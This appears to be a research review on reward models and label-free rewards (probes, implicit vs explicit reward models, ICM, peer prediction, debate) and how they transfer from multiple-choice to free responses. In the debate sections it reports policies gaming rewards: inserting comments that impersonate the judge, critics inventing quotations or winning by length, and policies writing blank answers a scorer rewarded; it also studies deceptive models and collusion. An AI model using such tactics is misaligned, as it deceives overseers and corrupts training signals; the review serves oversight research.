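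### A pair is also a closed format

Asking a scorer to pick the better of two responses is a two-option multiple-choice question, with the worse response as the distractor. If the worse response is short, garbled or off topic, the scorer can pick correctly from that flaw alone, without judging the content. During training, the policy writes all the answers. High accuracy on pairs of supplied essays is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the scorer will work in training, even when the essays are in the format the developer cares about.

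Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a scorer on answers from different sources. They fitted a probe to a 1.7-billion-parameter model to predict whether a response meets a single rubric criterion. They scored the probe by macro-F1, which averages performance on "met" and "not met" so that a scorer can't do well by always giving the more common label. The probe scored 0.835 on held-out science questions, where half of the responses were reference answers and half came from Qwen3-4B. It scored 0.741 on 1,200 responses from two other models.

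Some scorers also write their verdicts as text, which a program can't always read. Xie and colleagues tested Rubric-RM, a published model trained to pick the better of two responses, on two sets of rubric questions. The better of its two sizes was right on 57.5% and 67.0% of the pairs with readable verdicts. When unreadable verdicts were counted as wrong, the best results were 32.2% and 48.7%. The probe got 92.4% and 88.8%, though it had the advantage of being fitted to training questions from the same two sets.

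### Two reward models from one language model

How a reward model computes its number affects how well it copes with new wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues compare two kinds that a developer can build from the same language model with the same preference pairs. An explicit reward model adds a small linear layer to the language model:

$$r_{\text{EX}}(x, y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$$

Here $h_{x,y}$ is the model's internal representation of question $x$ with response $y$, and $u$ is a list of learned weights. An implicit reward model adds nothing and uses the probability that the language model gives the response:

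$$r_{\text{IM}}(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a copy from before training, and $\beta$ is a fixed positive number. Direct preference optimization trains this reward. Both kinds use the same training loss, $-\ln \sigma(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the reward for the preferred response $y^+$ rises relative to the reward for the rejected response $y^-$.

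To see how the two generalise, Razin, Lin and colleagues worked out what one training step on a pair does to the reward of some other response $\bar{y}$ to a question $\bar{x}$. They assumed that the internal representations stay fixed. For the explicit model, the change is

$$\Delta r_{\text{EX}}(\bar{x}, \bar{y}) = \eta g \,\langle h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $g$ is a positive factor that is larger when the model still ranks the pair wrongly. The new response gains reward if its representation resembles that of the preferred response more than that of the rejected one. Since representations largely encode meaning, a paraphrase of a good response gains too.

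The implicit model learns token by token. Training makes the tokens of the preferred response more likely. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, other tokens in the same position, often synonyms, become less likely. If the preferred response begins with "Certainly", then "Absolutely" may lose reward even though it means the same thing.

Razin, Lin and colleagues prove that this stops the implicit model from generalising at all in a simplified case where every training response is one token long and the representations are fixed. All rewards start at zero, and training changes the rewards of any two unseen tokens by the same amount, so the model can never rank one above the other. Option letters are one-token responses, so under these assumptions an implicit model trained on the letters A to D could not rank "Jupiter" above "Saturn" if each is also a single unseen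 token. An explicit model could do so if the same direction in its representations separates right from wrong for both letters and words, which is not guaranteed.

The cleanest experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agree, labelled as preferred, and four that disagree. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so training had lowered the reward of responses with the preferred meaning.

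A larger comparison used six language models with one to eight billion parameters. The table gives average pairwise accuracy in per cent:

| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | General chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
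| Mathematics | A second mathematics benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Razin, Lin and colleagues conclude that implicit models are less robust to changes in wording. The chat results only partly support this. When the wording changed, the explicit models lost 8.7 points and the implicit models lost 4.4, so the implicit models did worse on the new wording mainly because they started lower. The fall from 97.2% to 51.5% on mathematics is much stronger evidence, although the two benchmarks may differ in more than wording.

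The explicit models had no general advantage, and on mathematics and code the chat-trained implicit models beat them by almost ten points. In the last row, both kinds were near 50%, so a scorer with 97% accuracy on its own kind of problem was close to chance on others. All these responses were free text, so the tests changed the wording or the subject but never the format from answer letters to prose.

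A further experiment ruled out the explanation that implicit models rank badly because they also have to learn to write correct answers. The task was to tell whether a list of points in a network forms a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every point once. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%, yet it could not write a single correct route. The same model can therefore rank answers well without being able to write them, so a good ranking result is no evidence that it can produce correct answers.

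### From declared options to written answers

*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on moving a scorer from options to free responses. Its model takes a question with a list of declared options and returns a probability for each one, without writing any text. It runs its input through the same layers up to eight times, and the developers can read the probabilities after any of these passes, called loops. They trained the model on 12,800 decisions, all with declared options.

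The researchers then used SanSi's probabilities as the only reward for a policy that writes its own answers. The policy was SmolLM2-1.7B, trained with GRPO on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The set was not among SanSi's training sources. For each question:

1. The policy writes eight short answers without seeing any options.
2. A program merges answers that are nearly identical. The distinct answers become the options for SanSi.
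3. If there are fewer than four, the program adds short passages from the paragraphs as extra options.
4. Each answer's reward is the probability that SanSi gives to its option.

The reference answers played no part in the reward. After 400 training steps, a separate language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared the policy's answers to 3,000 test questions with the references. The results, averaged over three training runs, depend on the number of loops behind the reward:

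| Reward read after | Reward AUROC early in training | Correct (%) | Comparison (%) | Bridge comparison (%) | Compositional (%) | Inference (%) | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 37.0 | 50.1 | 48.0 | 34.7 | 15.3 | 2.6 |
| 1 loop | 0.779 | 37.5 | 49.2 | 41.2 | 46.3 | 13.2 | 5.5 |
| 2 loops | 0.857 | 46.0 | 52.8 | 47.2 | 51.5 | 32.7 | 4.3 |
| 4 loops | 0.914 | 51.1 | 54.8 | 50.0 | 55.7 | 43.7 | 3.9 |
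| 8 loops | 0.905 | 52.1 | 55.0 | 51.8 | 56.0 | 45.6 | 3.6 |

With eight loops, the share of correct answers rose from 37.0% to 52.1%. The answer to either kind of comparison question is yes, no or one of two names in the question, so guessing gets about half of them right. The policy started near that level on these questions and gained only four or five points. It gained far more on questions where it had to supply the answer itself, with 21 points on compositional questions, such as where a film's director was born, and 30 points on inference questions, which combine two facts.

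However, SanSi itself was still used in a closed format. It compared the policy's answers with one another, like the options of a multiple-choice question, and never scored an answer on its own. Its probabilities for a question also add up to 1, so if all eight answers are wrong, GRPO can still reinforce the most plausible one. The gain on inference questions was large even so, although only 15.3% of the answers were right at first. The method also depends on answers short enough to merge and list. Eight essays would rarely be similar enough to merge, and SanSi would have to process all of them at once.

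The one-loop reward had an AUROC of 0.779, well above chance, but the policy trained with it was no better overall. That policy gained almost 12 points on compositional questions and lost about 7 on bridge comparisons. If the AUROC pools answers to different questions, as it usually does, some of that 0.779 may reflect which questions were easy rather than which answers were right. Above 0.779, a higher AUROC generally went with a better policy. The four-loop and eight-loop rewards are too close to rank by AUROC or by policy performance.

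The one-loop reward also doubled the length of the answers without making more of them correct. Longer answers make exact matching misleading, even for the eight-loop policy. Its exact-match score barely changed in training, from 32.5% to 32.2%, but 17.5% of its answers contained the reference plus a few extra words, such as "Dr. Socrates (1935)" for "Dr. Socrates", and the grader accepted nearly all of these. In one of the four-loop runs, answers were even longer and averaged 4.7 words. That run scored about seven points lower than the other two on word overlap, but its share of correct answers was within a point of theirs. Gan and colleagues attribute the longer answers partly to the merging step. It counts an answer of two or more words and the same answer with one word added as the same option, so the reward can't favour the shorter one.

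The grader seems reliable enough to support a 15-point gain. It rejected all 499 answers that the researchers had paired with the wrong question, and when the researchers reworded its instructions, it gave the same label to 97.4% of 500 answers. However, no person checked its labels in these tests, and the experiment covers only one policy and one set of questions. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the achievable gain SanSi delivered, because it doesn't include a policy trained on the reference answers for comparison.

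### A probe moved from science to medicine

Xie and colleagues tested a probe designed from the start to score free responses. It gives a probability for each criterion, and the reward combines these probabilities using the rubric's weights. GPT-4o supplied the labels for fitting the probe, and the underlying language model stayed unchanged.

The same 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.443 when it wrote its judgements and 0.835 when the probe read its activations. A small model's poor written verdicts therefore don't show that it lacks the information to judge a response.

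The team then applied a probe fitted to science rubrics to medical ones without refitting it. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.718, compared with 0.782 for a probe fitted to medical rubrics. In the other direction, a medical probe scored 0.702 on science, compared with 0.754 for the science probe. Moving to a new subject lowered the score by five or six points. But both sets contain written responses with rubrics, so the format did not change. Nobody has used this method to test whether such a probe would still work if the output changed from option letters to paragraphs, or from paragraphs to tables.

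GRPO training with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe as the reward raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's score on held-out science rubrics from 0.232 to 0.643. GPT-4o graded this test and had also labelled the probe's training data, so the policy may have learned some of GPT-4o's preferences along with better science. Reassuringly, members of the research team preferred the trained policy's response in 72 of 100 blind comparisons.

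The policy also improved on GPQA-Diamond, from 0.335 to 0.388. Here the format changed from free responses to multiple choice, but a developer with a letter-based reward needs evidence about the opposite change. The gain, averaged over four orderings of the options, amounts to about ten of the 198 questions, so it could be partly due to chance. The starting model had no post-training, so part of the gain could also come from learning to state a final answer clearly, as Lyu found for other base models.

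### When the better scorer is the worse teacher

Gadetsky and colleagues built two process reward models from the same language model and solutions. One learned from human labels for each step. The other learned from a language model's own probabilities, without labels or an answer key. In the best-of-eight test, they scored 60.0% and 60.1%.

The two scorers behaved very differently as rewards. When the policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with the supervised scorer alone collapsed in fewer than 50 of the planned 532 iterations. Training with the unsupervised scorer finished and produced a policy that scored 82.9% on MATH-500, compared with 80.1% for a policy trained with an answer key. With a more general 7-billion-parameter model, both scorers eventually failed. The supervised scorer began to reward blank or nearly blank responses around iteration 30. About 70 iterations later, the policy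 trained with the unsupervised scorer began to write a single sensible step and stop.

A blank response is also a new output format, which the policy learned to produce during training. The best-of-eight test couldn't reveal the problem because the model that wrote its answers wasn't rewarded for leaving them blank. Adding blank, truncated and one-step responses to a scorer's test would catch the crudest cases before training.

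Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that their unsupervised scorer may be worse than the best supervised ones at locating errors, and conclude that accuracy is an incomplete guide to usefulness. They cite Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, who give a mathematical reason. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Learning also depends on how far apart they are, which Razin, Wang and colleagues measure by the variance of the reward over the policy's own answers to a question. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

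$$\text{Var}^{-1/3}$$

where Var is the average variance over the training questions at the start.

Suppose a policy gives four answers of different quality equally often. Scorer A gives them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, ranking every pair correctly. Scorer B gives the best answer 1 and the others 0, so it ranks only half the pairs correctly. But the variance of B's scores is 1,500 times as large, so the minimum training time with A is about 11 times as long. In a simplified model of a policy, Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate scorer can be slower than training with an almost entirely inaccurate one by any factor. A scorer can also separate one policy's answers well and another's hardly at all, so no single scorer is best for every policy.

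Xie and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch when they trained one policy with rewards from judges of different sizes:

| Judge | Macro-F1 on fixed responses | Policy's rubric score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

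Training with the most accurate probe produced the weakest policy, while training with the least accurate judge produced the second best. The accuracy figures only approximate those of the scorers used in training, because the team fitted the reward probe separately on a smaller set of responses. Even so, accuracy would have been a poor basis for choosing a scorer. Plesner and colleagues saw similar reversals among larger judges.

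Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave many of the policy's responses nearly the same extreme score, leaving GRPO little to compare. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so even closely spaced scores would produce full-sized advantages. But the division also amplifies any noise in the scores, and when the real differences are tiny, that noise may determine which answers GRPO reinforces. Razin, Wang and colleagues report that, in practice, low reward variance slows training even with methods such as GRPO.

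A change of subject can lower accuracy and also shrink the gap between the scores of two answers to the same question. Razin, Lin and colleagues measured the average gap, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores on the test. For explicit reward models trained on mathematics, this ratio was 1.60 on mathematics and 0.76 on chat and code. This suggests that more of the variation on chat and code was between questions, which GRPO can't use. Before training a policy, a developer can make the same measurement in a new format by scoring several of the policy's answers to each question.

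## Rewards built without an answer key and what they need from the format

The audio experiment could expose a misleading gain because its questions had reference answers that researchers could still use after removing the options. Many developers who need a learned scorer have no such answers, because they want to reward things like a good research plan or sound moral advice. Researchers who design rewards for these tasks test them on school mathematics, exam questions or code, where they can hide the answer key during training and use it afterwards to check the result. The test questions usually have a list of options, one short answer or a True-or-False verdict, while the intended tasks often have none of these. When researchers then apply the reward to the intended tasks, the format often changes and they no longer have a key to check the reward against.

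Internal Coherence Maximization, peer prediction and debate are three ways to build a reward without an answer key. In all three, the response and the verdict can have different formats. For example, a model may write an essay while the judge answers only "correct" or "incorrect".

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start from the idea that a pretrained model already has concepts such as truth and helpfulness, so training only has to draw them out. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a set of claims without human labels. For claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it searches for the set $D$ with the highest score:

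$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

The sum is the mutual predictability of the labels. It is high when the pretrained model assigns each label a high probability given all the other labelled claims. $I(D)$ counts the pairs of labels that break a logical rule, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between mutual predictability and this count.

Suppose one claim says honesty is more harmless than lying, and another says the reverse. A second pair of claims compares writing correct code with cheating on software tests in the same way. If exactly one claim in each pair is true, there are four possible labellings. Two are coherent, one in which honesty and correct code are more harmless and one in which lying and cheating are. Logic can't choose between those two, so the choice depends on the model's own concept of harm.

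Trying every labelling of a large set would take too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim and gives it the label that the model finds most probable.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries every consistent combination for the two claims and keeps the best.
4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it accepts the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

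Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models fine-tuned on reference or human labels. The last two columns give accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Claim to label True or False | Logical rule | Reference or human labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | A supplied answer is correct | Two different answers can't both be true | 92.0 | 90.9 |
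| GSM8K, school mathematics | A model's written solution is correct | Two different answers can't both be true | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| Alpaca, general requests | Response A is more helpful and harmless than B | "A beats B" contradicts "B beats A" | 65.5 | 68.0 |
| Blog posts | A man is more likely to have written A than B | "A beats B" contradicts "B beats A" | 80.5 | 79.7 |

ICM came close to the reference labels and beat the human ones on Alpaca, where only one person labeled each training pair. On the blog posts, people were right just 60% of the time. An older method that fits a probe using logical consistency alone reached 67% on GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca, so mutual predictability seems to account for most of ICM's performance.

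ICM's search needs a short list of labels because it compares their probabilities and tries combinations of them, which it couldn't do with every possible essay. For free responses, ICM therefore gives each text a verdict from a short list, as it does with the written solutions in GSM8K.

The logical rule is harder to apply to long responses. "Jupiter" and "Saturn" can't both be the planet with the shortest day, but two different explanations of Jupiter's short day can both be right. Only the rule about pairs still applies, and it excludes very little. Always preferring the longer response would satisfy it, and a model that learned the pattern could predict every label from the others. The search still needs the rule, because when Wen and colleagues removed it on Alpaca, the search almost always ended with the same label on every claim.

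They also built a task on which ICM should fail. The preferred poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun, but the model was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. A developer whose standard differs from the model's would likewise get labels that are coherent but follow the model's standard.

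### From True and False to a trained assistant

Wen and colleagues went on to train a policy that writes its own responses:

1. They made 5,000 claims that one output is more helpful, harmless and honest than another.
2. A version of ICM for long texts labelled the claims using the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet model.
3. They fine-tuned that model on the labels to produce a reward model.
4. A policy based on Claude 4 Sonnet practised mathematics, code and instruction-following tasks for 250,000 episodes, with the reward model scoring its responses.

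A second policy was trained with a reward model fitted to Anthropic's production-grade human labels. Both policies answered prompts from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus graded the responses. The two policies scored about the same on average, but the ICM policy did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

This is encouraging evidence that True-or-False labels can lead to a usable reward for free responses. But the final grader was also a reward model, and its grades are hardest to verify on chat, where the ICM policy did well. The policy did worse in the subjects where correctness is easiest to check. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because the human labels were better there.

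In another experiment, they made a second set of labels that matched ICM's accuracy but had random errors, and these worked substantially worse. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding better. If so, ICM's errors are systematic, which makes them easier for a policy to exploit.

### Moral judgements in the same format

Moral questions are a natural use for ICM because people disagree about the answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied it to four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The study turned every question into a claim to label True or False, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements, also has items with free-form answers, but the study used only the yes-or-no ones.

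ICM's labels agreed with those in Norm Bank at least 81% of the time for every model. On ETHICS, a benchmark divided by moral framework, the gains over simply asking the pretrained model were uneven:

| ETHICS task | Model | Asked directly (%) | ICM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Llama-3.1-8B | 65 | 86 |
| Commonsense morality | Mistral-7B | 67 | 96 |
| Utilitarianism | Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 60 |
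| Utilitarianism | Mistral-7B | 49 | 60 |
| Utilitarianism | Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 82 |

The commonsense task is to judge whether an act was clearly wrong, while the utilitarian task is to judge which of two situations is more pleasant, which often depends on details. The smaller gains on the utilitarian task suggest that ICM works best when a model already has a clear concept of the standard.

A third test measured whether models affirm human rights for 213 groups of people. On average, the pretrained models made errors on 11.97% of statements, their chat versions on 9.85% and ICM on 4.1%. Alizadeh and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in social bias. However, half of the statements are claims about how the world is, and the benchmark pairs every right with every group, including the right to leave one's country with people from North Korea. A labelling that affirms every right for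 everyone gets a perfect score, even where the facts differ. ICM favours simple, uniform rules like this one, so some of the improvement may reflect greater consistency instead of better moral judgement.

The team also trained a reward model on 4,000 ICM labels, then used it to label the rest of the roughly 199,000 training examples. The reward model was 71.3% to 75.4% accurate on held-out moral judgements. After 10,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, the policy trained with this reward model won 71.7% of comparisons with a policy trained on human labels. The judge isn't identified in the account of these comparisons, so it's hard to tell whether the winning responses were morally better or just more appealing. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the True-or-False accuracy carried over to free responses.

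### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Peer prediction comes from research on how to pay people for honest reports that nobody can check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how probable each answer is, first without help and then after reading one of the other answers. An answer earns a high score if reading it makes the others easier to predict:

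$$S_s = \sum_t \sum_j \big[\log P_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P_j(A_t)\big]$$

Here $A_s$ is the answer that receives the score, $A_t$ is the answer to predict, and $P_j$ is the probability from expert $j$.

Suppose models A and B answer that Jupiter has the shortest day, while C lies and answers Mercury. This example uses one expert and invented probabilities, and it leaves out the case in which an answer predicts itself. The expert initially gives each answer a probability of 0.10. Reading one Jupiter answer raises the probability of the other to 0.40. It also raises the probability of the Mercury answer to 0.12, because knowing the right answer can help the expert guess the likely mistakes. Reading the Mercury answer lowers the probability of each Jupiter answer to 0.05.

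A and B each score $\ln(0.40/0.10) + \ln(0.12/0.10)$, or 1.57, and C scores $2\ln(0.05/0.10)$, or −1.39. The expert doesn't need to identify the right planet to produce these scores.

If B also lies, and reading one Mercury answer raises the probability of the other to 0.40, the same rule rewards the lie. Each liar scores $\ln 4 + \ln 0.5$, or 0.69, while A scores only 0.36.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs about the answers, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. In an equilibrium, no model can expect to gain by changing its strategy alone, but several models might gain by changing theirs together. "Honest" means only that a model reports what it believes, so a mistaken belief that most of the models share can still earn a high score.

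Nothing in the scoring rule requires answer options. But when models have different prior beliefs, the proof requires many participants and many experts. The number of each must be at least

$$16K \ln\left(K + \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right), \quad \text{where } K = \frac{I_0 + L_0}{\epsilon}$$

$|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers, $\epsilon$ is the most that a model could gain by lying, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. $I_0$ limits how much one answer can reveal about another, and $L_0$ limits how far the models' beliefs differ. For a loose guarantee with $K = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires about 70 participants and 70 experts when the answers are four option letters, and about 79,000 of each when an answer can be any text of up to 1,023 ASCII characters. The method may work with far fewer, but for free responses the evidence for that has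 to come from experiments.

### Deception in free responses

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from exams and benchmarks, many of them multiple-choice, and rewrote them all as free-response questions. They used the answer keys only to measure accuracy. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which had instructions to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about sixty times smaller.

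The team first fine-tuned Llama on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs to prefer the answers with the highest peer-prediction scores to those with the lowest. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on verdicts from an ordinary language-model judge, even one with 7 billion parameters.

This experiment goes further than the ICM benchmarks because the policy wrote free responses and the final test used answer keys. But it restored an ability Llama already had. Training an ordinary Llama model the same way had little effect, so there's no evidence yet that the reward can teach a policy something new.

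The method also generally detected deception better when the expert was much weaker than the participants. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert has to rely on the answers it reads, so misleading answers harm its predictions more. The correlation between an individual answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion, so correct answers tended to score lower with the larger expert. An ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24.

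The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across mathematics topics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method did worst in some of the areas where developers are least likely to have a trusted answer key.

Without answer options, a small similarity in writing style can affect the score more than the final answer does. With option letters, the expert only has to predict one letter. Here the responses were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, and the score covered all of the reasoning. If a similar style makes each of 500 tokens 2% more probable, the score rises by $500 \times \ln 1.02$, or 9.9. Raising the probability of the right final answer from 0.10 to 0.90 adds only 2.2.

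Qiu and colleagues tested for this by using participants from different model families, with as many deceptive models as honest ones. Weak experts still detected deception better than strong ones, and did so again when the deceptive model had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to lie. Similarity between honest copies is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but these tests don't rule out a policy learning to raise its score through style.

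### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate gives a weak judge an argument against the answer as well as an argument for it. In its simplest form, two models defend opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure how much a procedure like this favours truth:

$$\log p_\top - \log p_\perp$$

Here $p_\top$ is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer when a model argues for it, and $p_\perp$ is the probability it assigns to the false answer when the model argues for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. In a small test on 100 school mathematics questions, debate favoured truth more than the alternatives did. A judge that questioned a single adviser did worse than one that heard no arguments.

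This measure needs one true and one false answer. Open questions don't come with a false answer, so a researcher has to invent one. An implausible one would make debate look better than it is, just as a weak distractor makes a multiple-choice question easier. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues themselves warn that procedures that do well in such tests may work only where the truth is known.

A debate between a proposer and a critic needs no supplied answers. The proposer writes its own answer, the critic agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge decides whether it is correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model must work out a rule and produce a grid of coloured cells. The paper compared debate with a setup in which the proposer argues for its answer without a critic.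 The last column gives the change in the judge's macro-F1.

| Debater and judge | Output | Debater solves alone (%) | Judge solves alone (%) | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Program | 73.7 | 65.2 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grid | 62.5 | 12.5 | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grid | 60.5 | 28.8 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Program | 67.7 | 59.0 | +1.4 |
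| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Program | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The last two changes could be due to chance. In the three pairings where debate helped, the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points. This is valuable for training because accepting a wrong answer reinforces it.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge did less checking of its own when it had a critic. In a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge had verified the answer in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made almost no difference in any pairing.

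Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They also did not train a policy on the verdicts or test any task without a clear right answer. Unlike a program that either passes or fails its tests, a research plan can have a good idea and a flawed control group. The critic could still point out the flaw, but a single verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" would not describe the plan. Elasky and colleagues suggest rubrics as the next step.

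### Debate as a training reward

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) went further by training a policy with RLAIF, reinforcement learning in which a language model supplies the reward. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned to write solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and, in a separate role, to criticise solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each final answer was correct, without using the answer key. If six votes accepted the answer, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

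The table shows the highest accuracy that each kind of training reached on held-out problems.

| Reward | Peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7 |
| Answer key | 77.3 |

Debate raised peak accuracy by two points, closing about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while rewards kept rising. The policy had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two-point gain because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall.

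The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues had to cap critiques at 150 words. They think debate training without such limits will probably teach the critic to exploit the judge. When they deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable but gave no advantage with the ordinary one.

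They also tried a judge that compared two solutions without a critic. The policy learned to exploit this judge faster than a judge that saw only one. Other rewards built from pairs, including ICM's reward models, may have the same weakness, though ICM's pairs come from a fixed set and the experiment used a different kind of scorer.

The solutions were free text, but each ended with a short answer in a marked box, and the judge only had to decide whether that answer was right. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks without verifiable answers, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

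### Which tests had a closed answer set

Across these studies, an open response usually went with a closed verdict or a known answer.

| Test | Response | Score or verdict | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM on TruthfulQA | From a supplied list | True or False | Reference labels |
| ICM on GSM8K | Written solution | True or False | Reference answers and steps |
| ICM on Alpaca | Pair of written responses | True or False | Majority of four people |
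| ICM assistant | Free response | Number from a reward model | Another reward model |
| Alizadeh and colleagues, benchmarks | Supplied claim | True or False | Benchmark labels |
| Qiu and colleagues, training | Free response | Gain in predictability | Answer keys |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | Argument for one of two answers | Probability | Answer key |
| Elasky and colleagues | Program or grid | Correct or incorrect | Test cases or exact match |
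| Kenton and colleagues | Solution with a short final answer | Share of eight votes | Answer key |

The supplied list, the supplied claims and the choice between two answers are closed answer sets. The ICM assistant comes closest to the intended use, but its check is among the least independent. No experiment trained the same scorer both with and without options, so none shows how much of a gain remains when the options are removed.

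### Agreement and persuasion without truth

ICM and peer prediction reward forms of agreement, while debate rewards persuasion. Answers can agree without being correct because models share a misconception, a writing style or training data, and a wrong argument can persuade because it is long or confident. A reward based on a policy's own majority vote can also favor a wrong answer if the policy gives it often.

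Removing the options makes two models less likely to agree on a wrong answer by chance. If each picks at random among three wrong options, they will match a third of the time. If they have to write an answer instead, such as a planet's name, there are more possible wrong answers, so a match is better evidence that they are right. Agreement is less reliable again for long responses, which can also resemble one another in length, layout and phrasing. It is probably most informative for short free answers, which fall between the option letters used in many benchmarks and the long texts that developers eventually want to score.

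Wen and colleagues answer the objection by requiring the labels to predict one another as well as be logically consistent, which excludes many arbitrary patterns. This works only if the intended concept stands out to the model. ICM means people don't have to label every example, but Wen and colleagues accept that someone still has to check whether the model has interpreted a standard as intended.

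Qiu and colleagues rely on a large and varied pool of models, in which a lie aimed at one listener is less likely to be rewarded. But in their tests with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers outscored honest ones once half of the participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers usually still scored higher, though results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. The team leaves collusion as an open problem. Variety also doesn't help against a mistake that most models share.

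Debate guards against false answers by giving an opponent more reward for exposing them. But the opponent may find it easier to mislead the judge than to explain the error. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the answer key to persuade the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, although a critic trained only to classify solutions learned to do so accurately. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites theoretical work in which systematic judge errors let dishonest debaters win, and tests panels of different judges as a possible remedy.

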